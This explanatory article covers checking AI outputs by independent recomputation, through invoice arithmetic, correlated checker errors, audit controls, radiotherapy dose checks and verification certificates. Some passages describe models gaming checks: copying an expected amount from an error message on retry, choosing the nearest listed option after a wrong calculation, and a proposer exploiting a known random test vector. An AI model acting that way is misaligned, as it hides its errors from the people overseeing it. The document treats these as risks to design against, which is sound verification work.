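# Independent recomputation as a check on AI outputs, and where it breaks down

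## What independent recomputation is and what agreement proves

Independent recomputation means checking an answer by obtaining the same quantity a second time, by a separate route, and comparing the two results. Bookkeepers and laboratories relied on it long before computers. When the answer comes from an AI system, the separate route may be a few lines of ordinary code, a different model, or a person with a calculator.

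The method appeals to developers because language models produce plausible output whether or not it is correct, and because a model's own stated confidence is a poor guide. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Singapore bank OCBC had two vision-language models (models that take images as well as text) extract fields from invoices and order forms and state a confidence for each field. They then measured how often a correct field had a higher confidence than a wrong one. Chance would give 0.5, and the results ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, depending on the model and the documents. Cook writes in *Automation and Validation* that an AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable, provided its users can find the other 10%.

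### A worked case

The billing guide of Peppol, an international network for exchanging electronic invoices, includes an invoice with three lines. Line 1 is for 4,000 euros and is taxed at 25%. Line 2 is for 2,000 euros and is exempt. Line 3 is for 900 euros and is taxed at 25%. The seller adds a cleaning charge of 200 euros and subtracts a discount of 100 euros, both at the 25% rate.

Suppose a model reads this invoice and reports tax of 1,750 and a total of 8,750. A short program groups the line items by tax rate and gets 4,000 + 900 + 200 − 100 = 5,000 at 25% and 2,000 at zero. The amount before tax is therefore 7,000, the tax is 1,250 and the total is 8,250. Both of the model's figures are 500 too high because it also applied 25% to the exempt line.

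The model is the proposer, the AI system whose output is being tested. The quantity is the pair of figures, tax and total, so a wrong bank account number on the same invoice would pass. The separate route is the program. A comparison rule defines what counts as a match, including a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as agreement. The check also needs an action for a mismatch, such as rejecting the invoice or sending it to a clerk.

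Rule R120 in the validation rules of Peppol (2026) recomputes the net amount of each invoice line as quantity times unit price, plus charges, minus discounts. Ten units at 100, with a charge of 1 and a discount of 101, must come to 900. The rule allows a difference of 0.02 and flags any larger difference as "fatal".

The tolerance allows for rounding, which can make correct calculations differ by a cent or so. Without it, a program would reject some correct invoices. eConnect's *Rounding differences in UBL invoices* starts with a price of 12.10 euros including 21% tax. That is exactly 10.00 before tax, so three units come to 36.30 whether the tax is included in the unit price or added to the net total. A price of 9.99 including tax rounds to 8.26 before tax. Three units then come to 24.78 plus 5.20 tax, or 29.98, while three times 9.99 is 29.97.

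A generous tolerance can let errors through. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues, 2025) accepted sums on receipts that balanced to within 0.5%. On a total of 8,250 euros, that is a margin of about 41 euros, so a model that misread the total as 8,280 would pass, whereas Peppol's two-cent tolerance would catch the error.

A mismatch shows that at least one of the two results is wrong, or that the document contains an error. Hemmer and colleagues had an annotator correct the labels on two sets of receipts by hand, and 3.5% of the receipts in one set and 4.5% in the other still failed the arithmetic. Ambiguous commas and decimal points caused most of the failures, but on a few receipts the shop's own arithmetic was wrong.

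### Checks that resemble recomputation

People use "verified" for several procedures that give much weaker assurance than independent recomputation, or a different kind. The most similar is re-execution, which means running the same program or model again on the same input. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) describes a legitimate use for it. A validator regenerates part of another agent's text with the same model, random seed, software and type of processor. The text should then be identical, so any difference reveals tampering. A match establishes that the text came from that model, but not that the text is true, since the model will repeat any mistake built into it.

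Running a model again with some randomness left in gives a little more information. Jin and colleagues ran the model on each document five times and counted how many of the five answers agreed. This catches errors that vary from run to run but misses those the model repeats every time, which included many of the extraction errors. As a signal of correctness, agreement among the five answers scored between 0.54 and 0.73, which was no better than the model's stated confidence and took five times as many calls.

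A consistency check tests the proposer's figures against one another. For invoices, the usual check is that net plus tax equals gross. The faulty answer above passes because 7,000 + 1,750 = 8,750, and only a recalculation from the line items and their tax rates finds the error. Cook calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. Hemmer and colleagues trained a small model on one of their receipt collections, and 85% of its outputs then satisfied every arithmetic constraint. Of those, 83.5% were correct in every field, compared with 74% of all outputs. The check helped, but about one in six of the documents that passed still contained an error. It also can't detect errors in fields that aren't part of any sum, such as an item's name.

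A certificate is extra output that lets a simple program confirm an answer without redoing the work. If a system reports that 8,633 is not prime and supplies the factors 89 and 97, the checker only has to multiply them. This often takes far less computation than finding the answer again. It can also give stronger assurance than a second computation, because a correct multiplication proves that the number is not prime, however the system found the factors. But some problems have no certificates. For example, there is no short proof that a blurred digit on a scan is a 5.

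The last related check is a reviewer's opinion. A person or a second model reads the answer, perhaps with the source beside it, and judges whether it looks right. This produces no second figure to compare with the first. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model acting as judge is prone to the same bias towards plausible text as the model that wrote the answer. If a search step has fetched a confidently worded but wrong passage, both may accept it. The researchers work for a company that sells AI systems to regulated businesses, but their argument does not depend on its product. A second model can still take part in independent recomputation if it works out the tax itself and the comparison happens afterwards.

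### What two routes can share

Two routes are never separate in every respect, and a match is worth less the more they have in common. Five things matter most:

- *Inputs.* In the invoice case the program needs line items, and in many systems the same model supplies them. If the model misreads line 2 as taxable at 25%, the program receives a taxable amount of 7,000 and calculates 1,750. The two results then agree to the cent and both are wrong.
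- *The specification*, meaning the statement of what a correct answer must satisfy. If the tax rate changed last month and nobody updated the rule, a model prompted with the old rate and a program written from it will make the same error on every invoice.
- *Method.* Two programs may call the same library function, or round at the same wrong step.
- *Training data.* Two language models have usually learned from much of the same text, including its misconceptions.
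- *Sight of the other's answer.* A checker that knows the proposed figure can drift towards it.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), which compares ways to get better answers from small language models, describes a recomputation that shared inputs and method with the original analysis. After finding two scoring problems in their project, the researchers wrote a second program that recomputed the paper's accuracies and costs without using any of the original analysis code. All 96 comparisons agreed. The researchers warned that this was not proof, because both programs used the same grading module and the same stored records. The agreement did rule out a mistake in adding up the results, which was the kind they had made before.

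The evidence on training data is suggestive but thin. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 46 hard science questions. In one comparison, there were only 12 questions that both models got wrong, too few to show that they chose the same wrong option more often than chance. On one question, though, all four models in the study answered D, while the official key is B. The models may share a misconception, or the key may be wrong.

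*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) shows how strongly seeing possible answers can influence a model. Three leading models solved the same problems twice, once by writing code to compute the answer and once with a list of options in view. They scored 30 to 45 percentage points higher with the options, and 20 to 39 points of that gap remained after adjustments that included a looser standard for near-misses. The transcripts show part of the reason. A model would calculate a badly wrong value and then choose the nearest option, in the clearest cases while stating that its own value was not listed. A checker that sees the proposer's figure before it starts is in the same position, with a single option in view.

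### How often two checkers miss the same error

The cost of sharing can be written down exactly for the simplest case, in which two checkers each accept or reject a set of claims. Consider only the claims that are false. Let p1 be the share of them that the first checker wrongly accepts, and p2 the share that the second wrongly accepts. False agreement, FA, is the share that both accept, so that nobody raises a flag. Then

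FA = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)p2(1−p2))

where ρ is the error correlation, which measures how much more often the two err on the same claims than chance would produce. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Score each checker 1 when it errs and 0 when it does not. The covariance of the two scores is FA − p1·p2, and the standard deviation of a score that is 1 with probability p is √(p(1−p)). Correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and rearranging gives the identity.

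FA cannot exceed min(p1, p2), because the two checkers cannot err together more often than the more accurate one errs. FA can fall below p1·p2 if the checkers tend to err on different claims, in which case ρ is negative.

Now let one checker accept 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, they accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. The better checker errs on 5%, so the weaker one, by disagreeing, exposes nine tenths of the better one's errors. Here is what happens as the correlation rises:

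| Error correlation ρ | False agreement | Share of the better checker's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 64% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum for these error rates) | 5.0% | 0% |

The value 0.36 is realistic. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports it as a measured average between models of the same family. At that level, false agreement is nearly six times as common as it would be if the checkers' errors were independent, although neither checker is less accurate. Testing each checker alone and multiplying the two error rates would not reveal this increase.

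However, correlation is only one of the two terms, so a less correlated checker can still increase false agreement. Suppose an engineer replaces the checker that accepts 10% of false claims with an unrelated model that accepts 20%, but whose errors correlate at only 0.30 with the better checker's. False agreement rises from 2.9% to 3.6%. The identity also leaves out true claims, so a useless checker that rejected everything would have a false-agreement rate of zero.

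How strongly agreement supports a particular claim also depends on the share of claims that were false to begin with. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 claims are false and, for simplicity, that both checkers accept every true one. The better checker alone lets 100 false claims through. Requiring both to accept reduces this to 10 if their errors are independent, or 57 if their errors have a correlation of 0.36. In the correlated case, about 0.7% of the claims that both accept are false. If the proposer were less reliable and half of the 10,000 claims were false, the same two checkers, with the same correlation, would let 143 through, and 2.8% of the claims they both accepted would be false.

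### Why numbers are kinder than yes or no

Two checkers that answer yes or no always agree when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer. A numerical answer can be wrong in many ways, so comparing two wrong answers can still reveal an error. If one route drops a line of an invoice and the other misreads a digit, their totals will almost certainly differ, and the comparison will flag the invoice even though neither total is right. The probability of false agreement on a numerical answer is the probability that both routes are wrong, multiplied by the probability that two wrong answers fall within tolerance of the same value. The second factor is 1 for yes/no answers, and would be 1/3 for a question with four options if wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options.

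Wrong answers are not spread evenly across the possibilities. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that a model can pick the same plausible wrong option in every sample, and that particular wrong answers recur even when the question offers no options. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that when eight candidate answers to a medical multiple-choice question all agreed, they were wrong between 13.4% and 22.3% of the time, depending on the question set.

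How much numerical answers help depends on why the errors are correlated. If the earlier pair of routes, with error rates of 10% and 5% and a correlation of 0.36, now produces numbers, both are wrong on 2.9% of questions. The errors may coincide because some questions are hard, with each route going wrong in its own way. If two such errors match one time in a hundred, false agreement falls to about 0.03%. But if the whole excess over chance comes from causes that push both routes to the same wrong value, false agreement stays at about 2.4%, and asking for a number helps very little.

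On six chemistry and physics questions in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a study of agreement among four different models, all four gave the same answer and were marked wrong. On balance, these cases favour the common cause as the explanation for agreement. Two were grading artefacts, in which the models were right but had written the answer in a different form. Each of the other four came from a convention or rule of thumb that all the models applied. On one chemistry question, every model calculated an energy of 1900 kilojoules per mole, while the reference answer was 11.44 kilojoules per gram, the same quantity in the unit the question's author had in mind.

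## Recalculating business and clinical figures by fixed rules

When a figure follows from a known rule, ordinary code can recompute it for almost nothing, and the code shares no training data with the model that proposed the figure. Companies, banks and hospitals set up such checks long before language models existed, to catch human error and fraud, and much of what they learned applies to AI systems.

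### Controls that predate AI

Many companies will not pay a supplier until the purchase order, the delivery note and the invoice agree, a check called three-way matching. Suppose a factory's purchase order is for 500 valves at 16 dollars each. The warehouse counts only 480 on arrival and writes that number on the delivery note, but the supplier bills the factory 8,000 dollars, the price of all 500. A clerk or a program compares the three documents, finds that the invoice charges for 20 valves too many, and holds the payment. The factory owes 7,680 dollars. The check works because the buyer, the warehouse and the supplier each record what they know. An inflated invoice passes only if the order or the delivery note contains a matching error.

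Maker-checker controls require one employee to enter a transaction, such as a payment, and another to approve it. The software refuses an approval from the login that made the entry. This makes theft by one person harder, but it is weaker against honest mistakes because the approver usually sees the completed entry and may approve it without checking. Some systems hide the first entry and make the second employee retype the amount and account number. The system can then compare two separate results, as when two nurses calculate a dose of medicine separately.

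Auditors recalculate figures after the event. For companies listed in the United States, they follow *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which distinguishes recalculation from reperformance. Recalculation means checking the arithmetic, for example by adding up a list of unpaid invoices again. Reperformance means independently repeating one of the company's own procedures, such as matching a batch of invoices to their orders and delivery notes. The international standard, ISA 500, also includes both. Neither procedure shows that the underlying records are true, since an auditor can add up a list of invented invoices without finding anything wrong. The PCAOB therefore also requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of the information a company gives them, or the company's controls over it.

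Some of these rules apply almost directly to AI. The PCAOB treats an original document as more reliable than a digitised copy, whose reliability depends on the controls over the conversion. A model that extracts figures from a scanned invoice performs such a conversion. Under the same standard, auditors cannot make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same type. Correlated errors cause the same problem in checks on AI outputs.

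Banks face a harder problem when no rule gives the right answer. A trader who holds a rarely traded bond has to estimate its value, and may gain from a high estimate. In independent price verification, a department that does not report to the trading desk values the bond again from outside quotes. If the trader values bonds at 98.5% of their $10 million face value and the quotes average 97.9%, the gap is $60,000. A gap beyond the bank's tolerance leads to an inquiry or an adjustment. The quotes can share a mistake too, because dealers watch one another's prices and often use similar models.

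For estimates such as future loan losses, a bank can build a second model as a benchmark and compare the two. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American regulators issued new guidance on such models, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), to replace the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. They also withdrew three other documents, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The regulators name comparison with other models as one way to judge whether a model is sound, and advise banks to consider the risk that several models rely on the same assumptions, data or methods. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets, and the regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

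If a bank has a language model propose figures and a program recalculate them, the guidance from the Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators covers neither part. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because it is new and changing quickly. It also excludes simple arithmetic, as well as rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The bank's own risk managers therefore have to decide what controls such a system needs. The agencies plan to request information on AI models, including generative ones, according to the accounting firm KPMG.

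### A model proposes and code recalculates

In an AI version of three-way matching, the model reads the documents and code does the arithmetic. Suppose the factory keeps its accounts in euros and the exchange rate is 0.90 euros to the dollar.

1. The model reads the supplier's invoice and fills in a form with the order number, quantity, price, amount to pay and due date. It proposes 7,200 euros, which is 500 × 16 × 0.90.
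2. A program uses the order number to fetch the agreed price from the purchasing system, the quantity received from the warehouse system and the exchange rate from the company's rate table. It ignores the model's version of these figures.
3. The program calculates 480 × 16 × 0.90 = 6,912 euros. It also works out the due date from the payment terms and compares the amount with the limit above which a manager must sign.
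4. The two amounts differ by 288 euros, so the program blocks the payment and sends a clerk both figures, with the inputs behind each.

The second step matters most, because it keeps the model's figures out of the program's calculation.

The design must also specify what happens after a mismatch. If the model gets an error message containing the expected amount and is allowed to try again, it can copy that amount, so a match on the second attempt provides no evidence about the invoice. The model also should not have permission to approve payments, edit the rate table or widen the tolerance, for the same reason that maker-checker software blocks approval from the login that made the entry.

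Once the program has calculated its own figure, the company can pay that amount and no longer needs the model's arithmetic. It still needs the model to identify the invoice's supplier and order, and to classify each line as goods or freight. No formula can recalculate those choices, so most of the remaining risk lies in them.

### What a tolerance costs

Correct invoices can differ from the recalculated amount by more than rounding. A supplier may add a small freight charge, for example, or convert a price at the previous day's exchange rate. Suppose the factory receives 10,000 invoices a month, of which 200 are wrong, and a clerk's review of a blocked invoice costs 10 euros and always finds the error. With invented but plausible numbers, three tolerances compare as follows:

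| Tolerance (euros) | Correct invoices blocked | Wrong invoices paid | Cost of reviews (euros) | Overpayments (euros) | Total cost (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 900 | 0 | 11,000 | 0 | 11,000 |
| 5 | 100 | 30 | 2,700 | 60 | 2,760 |
| 50 | 10 | 110 | 1,000 | 2,060 | 3,060 |

The tightest setting costs about four times as much as the middle one, and in practice it may still miss some errors. Four out of five invoices it blocks are correct, and a clerk who keeps finding nothing wrong will start to approve them unread.

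The loosest setting looks only slightly worse than the middle one because the table covers only accidental errors. A supplier who learns the limit can add 49 euros to every invoice. The factory can reduce this risk by setting a separate tolerance for each cause of difference: two cents for rounding, zero for quantities, and a capped allowance for freight.

### Four errors that pass

Some errors pass the check at any tolerance because the figure the model proposes exactly matches the one the program calculates. In each of the following cases, both figures are 6,912 euros.

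In the first case, the warehouse counted 430 valves and wrote the number on a paper delivery note. The model misread the scanned note as 480 and stored that figure in the warehouse system. The program later used that figure as its "source record", and the factory overpaid by 720 euros. If a warehouse worker had typed in the count, the model and the program would have had separate inputs.

An outdated rate table has the same effect on every invoice in that currency. If the dollar has fallen to 0.87 euros but the table still shows 0.90, and the model's instructions include the same table, the factory overpays by 230.40 euros. The program can reject a table more than a day old, but it needs a second source to find a wrong rate in a fresh one.

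A programmer can also correctly implement a rule that is itself wrong. Say the contract lowers the price to 15 dollars for orders of 500 or more, but an employee summarised this as "more than 500". The purchasing system and the model's instructions both follow the summary, and the supplier does not mention the discount. The factory orders exactly 500 and overpays by 432 euros. Testing the program will not reveal the error if the testers take their expected results from the same summary.

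Someone who knows the business has to check the rule itself, which is slow. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026), by an engineer who helps companies replace old software, describes an AI agent that took five minutes to write more than 2,500 words on what one old program module did. The customer's experts skimmed the beginning and said it looked good. The engineer recommends having experts confirm or correct the extracted rules one at a time. A more expensive check is to run the old and new systems side by side on live transactions and count the differences. This can expose a rule the new system gets wrong, but an error copied from the old system will produce no difference.

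The last error involves a figure that nobody chose to recompute. The supplier sends the same invoice by post and by email, with a different reference number on each. The quantity, price, rate and due date are correct on both. The program checks how many valves arrived but not how many the factory has already paid for, so the factory pays 6,912 euros twice.

### Radiotherapy as a measured case

Few companies publish how often their checks miss errors. Better figures exist for radiotherapy, because physicists can measure the dose a machine delivers and use that measurement as a reference. A treatment plan sets the angles, shapes and intensities of the radiation beams, and planning software calculates the dose each part of the body will receive. Before treatment, a hospital can check the plan by running it on a detector with no patient present, or by recalculating the dose with a second program.

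Kry and colleagues (2019) compared recalculation with measurement as checks on plans for intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), in which the machine varies the beam's intensity to fit the dose to the tumour. Their paper, *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans*, used results from a service that tests hospitals' radiotherapy with a phantom, a model of a head and neck that records the dose it receives. Each hospital planned a treatment for the phantom, irradiated it, and submitted the result of its own measurement check. The service also recalculated each plan with a separate program and its own reference models of the treatment machines. The researchers then compared both checks with 339 phantom results to see which check had predicted the failures. At the usual clinical thresholds, recalculation was 12 times as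 sensitive as measurement.

In 2018, Kry presented an earlier version of the study with 337 cases. Only 18 phantoms failed, of which measurement caught 1 (6%) and recalculation caught 13 (72%). The factor of 12 between these rates is imprecise because so few phantoms failed, but the gap is too large to put down to luck. Recalculation still missed 5 of the 18 and raised more false alarms than measurement. In the published study, neither method was good at finding modest errors.

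The service's reference models probably contributed to the result because they did not depend on the hospital's own beam data. An error in those data therefore could not enter both calculations. This independence matters because mistakes in planning software usually affect a whole hospital rather than one patient, as Barnes (2025) notes in the review *A pathway away from measurement‐based patient‐specific QA*. Like errors from the outdated rate table, these mistakes recur in case after case.

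The rule for comparing the two calculations can matter as much as the calculations themselves. Wegener, Abu Rashed and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation for head and neck treatment plans*, recalculated 30 real plans and 30 versions with planted errors. They then applied different rules to the same results:

| Comparison rule | False alarms (of 30 real plans) | Errors missed (of 30 altered plans) |
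|---|---|---|
| Enough points on the two dose maps agree, allowing for 2% in dose and 2 mm in position | 1 | 16 |
| No dose measure for the tumour regions differs by more than 1.5% | 9 | 4 |

The first rule averages over the whole map, so thousands of points that agree can hide a serious difference in one place. In a smaller follow-up test, one faulty plan passed this rule even though the two calculations of the dose to a salivary gland differed by 16%.

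Wegener and colleagues also checked the plans by measurement, which raised 9 false alarms and missed 7 errors. Many of the missed errors concerned the density of the patient's body, which this check cannot test because the hospital runs the plan on a detector instead of the patient. The second program caught most of them, but it could not have found a fault in the machine. The program's vendor had built its beam model from measurements the hospital supplied. The researchers recommend collecting those separately from the measurements behind the planning software.

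Hospitals face the same trade-off over tolerances as the factory, but they must weigh false alarms against patient safety. *Independent secondary dose calculation for patient‐specific quality assurance* (2025) reports that the workload from false alarms usually determines how strict a hospital can be. In clinic data from *Evidence-based design of a patient-specific quality assurance program* (2026), 57% of alarms were real problems when the recalculation used the original planning scan, compared with 76% when it used a newer scan taken at the treatment machine.

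A mismatch can also be hard to interpret. *Stereotactic body radiotherapy to the left lung in right lateral decubitus* (2026) describes a lung cancer plan on which two programs disagreed by more than 5% about the dose to the tumour. When the hospital measured the plan on a detector, 98.6% of points agreed with the plan. But the physicists suspected that the programs disagreed partly because they allowed differently for the low density of lung tissue, and the measurement could not test this because the detector did not simulate a lung. The measurement was good evidence that the machine could deliver the plan, but much weaker evidence about which program had calculated the patient's dose correctly.

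AI now produces some treatment plans, and the same checks apply to them. In *Automatic radiotherapy planning for deliverable plans using deep learning dose prediction* (2025), a neural network predicts a suitable dose distribution for a patient with gynaecological cancer. Conventional planning software then searches for beam settings that come close to producing it. That software also calculates the final dose, and the researchers put the finished plans through the usual patient-specific checks.

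Those checks do not show that a plan is good for the patient. *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use* (2026) cites earlier trials in which 86% of automatically generated prostate plans and 87% of AI-made proton plans for throat cancer were clinically acceptable. The other plans may have contained no calculation errors. If a plan gives a healthy organ too much radiation but lists that dose correctly, a second program will confirm the figure.

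Recalculation also has an advantage over measurement as planning gets faster. Some hospitals now make a new plan each day while the patient lies on the treatment couch. Barnes points out that this leaves no opportunity to measure the plan before treatment, but that a program can recalculate it.

### How firms check AI figures

In business, many people check an AI's figure by asking another AI. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reports on a survey by the research company GWI in which 56% of British business leaders had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Developers also use models as checkers. In *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by LangChain, which makes tools for building AI agents, 53.3% of respondents used a model to judge outputs and 59.8% used human review.

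The most detailed figures come from Databox's *Using AI You Don't Trust* (2026), a June survey of just over 100 business users. During the previous month, 37% had checked an AI's answer by asking a different AI the same question, 32% had asked themselves whether the answer felt right, and 15% had run the same prompt again in the same AI (re-execution). Only 23% had recalculated the number from the source data.

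Databox also showed respondents an AI-written business summary with three planted errors, alongside the data needed to find them. Only 5% found all three, 25% found none, and 14% rejected a correct average. People who said they usually went back to the source data caught nearly three times as many errors as those who asked a second AI. That comparison is based on a few dozen people at most, and those who checked the source may simply have been more careful or better with numbers. Databox sells software that connects AI to company data, so the result suits its business.

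Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower not faster* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 British decision-makers, 99% of whom spent some time each week checking AI output. One in five redid some or all of the task manually. A program could instead recalculate totals, tax and due dates for every transaction, provided someone had written down the rules and kept the source records separate from the model's output.

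## Which results can be checked more cheaply than they were produced

Recalculating an invoice takes as much computing as calculating it the first time, but this hardly matters because both take a fraction of a second. When a problem takes a computer hours or days, solving it again could double the computing required. For some of these problems, the proposer can supply a certificate that lets a checker verify the answer without repeating the computation.

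### Three certificates worked by hand

The greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. A checker can easily confirm that 18 divides both numbers, since 252 = 14 × 18 and 198 = 11 × 18. But 9 also divides both, so this test alone would accept a wrong answer. An extended version of Euclid's method, the standard way to find the divisor, also produces two coefficients, here 4 and −5, such that

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

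Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must divide the left side of this equation, so it also divides 18 and cannot be larger than 18. If a proposer claims 9, no coefficients will work, because every such combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18.

The next problem needs one kind of certificate for "yes" and another for "no". A host wants to seat guests at two tables so that nobody shares a table with someone they have quarrelled with. If this is possible, the certificate is a seating plan, and the checker confirms that each pair who quarrelled are at different tables. If it is impossible, the certificate is a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Say Ann has quarrelled with Ben, Ben with Carla, Carla with Dev, Dev with Ella, and Ella with Ann. If Ann sits at table 1, Ben must sit at table 2, Carla at 1, Dev at 2 and Ella at 1, the same table as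 Ann. Mathematicians call the seating plan a two-colouring of a graph, and the ring an odd cycle.

A linear programme is a problem of maximising or minimising a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums. For example, a joiner earns 30 euros on a table, which takes two hours of cutting and one of finishing, and 20 euros on a chair, which takes one hour of each. The joiner has 100 hours for cutting and 80 for finishing. A solver returns a plan of 20 tables and 60 chairs, which uses all the available hours and earns 1,800 euros. Could another plan earn more?

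The certificate prices every hour at 10 euros. At that price, a table uses 30 euros' worth of time and a chair 20, which is exactly what each earns. All the available hours together are worth 1,000 + 800 = 1,800 euros, so no plan can earn more than that.

In general, the problem is to maximise cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0. The certificate, called a dual solution, is a list of prices y ≥ 0 with yᵀA ≥ cᵀ. For every permitted plan x,

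cᵀx ≤ yᵀAx ≤ yᵀb.

In linear programming, a proposed plan that satisfies the constraints is optimal if its value equals the bound given by a solution to the dual problem. Fast solvers round their arithmetic, so the two values rarely match exactly. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes a remedy in which the solver uses rounded arithmetic to identify which constraints determine the optimum, and a second program then computes both solutions in exact fractions.

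### What a user still has to trust

McConnell and colleagues trace their interest in certificates to a bug in the software library LEDA. In 1991 the library gained a program that tested whether a graph could be drawn without crossing lines. Two years later a researcher sent LEDA's creators a graph that the program had wrongly rejected, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The published algorithm was correct, but the code contained a mistake that took days to find. The creators concluded that a program should justify its answers in a form the user can easily check.

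With a certificate, the user doesn't need to trust the proposer but still relies on the checker's code. This is a smaller risk because checkers are usually short. LEDA's program for one matching problem has 280 lines and its checker has 26. For the drawing problem, the program has 900 lines and the checker has 130.

The checker also needs the original input. If a program sorts a list of names, a checker that looks only at the output can confirm that the names are in order, but not that they are the same names. The checker should therefore keep its own copy of the input, which the proposer cannot change.

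Some certificates depend on a condition that would take a long time to test. To prove that a name is missing from an alphabetical list, a program can point to two neighbouring entries that the name would fall between. This proves nothing if the list is out of order, and testing the order of the whole list takes far longer than the search did.

The user also has to understand why the certificate proves the answer. This is often much easier than understanding how the proposer found the certificate, or why one always exists. The host, for example, only needs to see that this ring of five rules out two tables. A certificate does not protect against a wrong specification. If the specification gives the joiner 100 hours for cutting but he really has 90, the prices still prove only that the plan is best for 100 hours.

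Certificates can be slow to produce. McConnell and colleagues put the slowdown for the drawing problem at between two and ten times. But the proposer can't avoid this slowdown by giving only a "yes" or "no". If a quick and reliable checker existed for such answers, anyone could solve the problem just as quickly by submitting "yes" and seeing whether it passed. The proposer therefore has to supply information it found while solving the problem.

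### Testing a matrix product at random

That argument does not apply to answers with many parts. These sometimes have a quick test that needs no certificate. Schoolchildren, for example, used to check multiplication by casting out nines. To test 89 × 97 = 8,633, they added the digits of each number repeatedly until one digit remained, which gives 8, 7 and 2. Since 8 × 7 = 56 also reduces to 2, the product passes. The wrong answer 8,363 passes too, because swapping digits never changes their sum. Dividing by 7 and comparing remainders would expose that error but miss others. McConnell and colleagues show that choosing the divisor at random from a large enough set of primes catches any given error with high probability.

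In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds applied the same idea to matrices, the tables of numbers whose multiplication takes up most of the computation in a neural network. A proposer claims that the product of two n-by-n matrices, A and B, is C. The checker proceeds as follows:

1. After receiving C, it draws a vector r of n entries by tossing a coin for each, 0 or 1.
2. It computes Br, and multiplies the result by A to get A(Br).
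3. It computes Cr.
4. It rejects C if the two vectors differ. Otherwise it repeats the test with a new r.

In exact arithmetic, a correct C always passes. If C is wrong, D = AB − C has a row with a non-zero entry d. That row times r equals d times one coin toss (0 or 1), plus a sum that depends only on the other tosses. Whatever the other tosses are, the totals for 0 and 1 differ by d, so at most one is zero. Each trial therefore misses the error with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent trials all miss it with probability at most 1/1,048,576.

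A trial takes three matrix-vector products, or about 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ for multiplying the matrices the ordinary way. For n = 10,000, 20 trials take 0.6% as many multiplications as the full product. Faster ways to multiply matrices exist, but UC Davis' *Lecture 10* points out that their code is more complicated and so more likely to contain bugs. The code for the test is still only a few lines long.

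*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) gives an example that shows why r has to be random. The rows of A are (2, 3) and (3, 4), and those of B are (1, −6) and (1, 6). The correct product has rows (5, 6) and (7, 6), but a memory fault swaps its columns, giving (6, 5) and (6, 7). A checker that always used r = (1, 1) would accept the wrong product, because it would compare only row sums, which are 11 and 13 in both cases. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both expose the fault, while (0, 0) does not. Choosing r at random from these four vectors therefore catches this fault exactly half the time.

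A proposer that knows r in advance can exploit the same weakness. It can add 5 to one entry and subtract 5 from another in the same row, if r has ones in both positions, or change any entry that r multiplies by zero. The checker therefore draws r only after receiving C. The fixed vector of ones is still useful when there is at most one error. Gąsieniec, Levcopoulos and colleagues (2016), in *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products*, use it to find the row containing the error, then recompute that row.

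Computers round most fractions, so A(Br) and Cr can differ slightly even when C is as accurate as the machine allows. The checker therefore needs a tolerance, which hides small errors. Veit (2026), in *Kernel Contracts*, planted single wrong entries of different sizes in matrix products. With 20 trials, the test never caught errors of half the tolerance threshold or less, and always caught those at least 1.5 times the threshold. More trials would not help catch the smaller errors, because multiplying by 0 or 1 cannot enlarge an error.

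Veit also found that the time saved depends heavily on matrix size. On an Nvidia H100 chip, ten trials took 0.48% as long as computing the product for n = 32,768, but 1.85 times as long for n = 1,024. Such chips multiply large matrices very efficiently, but during the test's narrow multiplications they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory.

The test saves no computation, even in theory, when a matrix multiplies a single vector, according to *Maverick* (2026), which concerns checking language-model computations that a user delegates to another machine. Computing Ab directly takes about n² multiplications, and so does the test. But if the same A multiplies many vectors, the checker can compute rᵀA once, store it, and compare (rᵀA)b with rᵀc for each claimed result c. Each comparison then needs only about 2n multiplications. In *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*,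 Wasserman and Blum recommend this kind of preparation, in which a checker generates and processes its random bits in advance. The checker must keep r secret for as long as it uses r.

### Program checkers

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) turned such tests into a general theory. A program checker judges a program's output on one input, and may run the program on other inputs to do so. With high probability, the checker must accept if the program is correct on every input and reject if the output being checked is wrong. If that output is right but the program is wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject.

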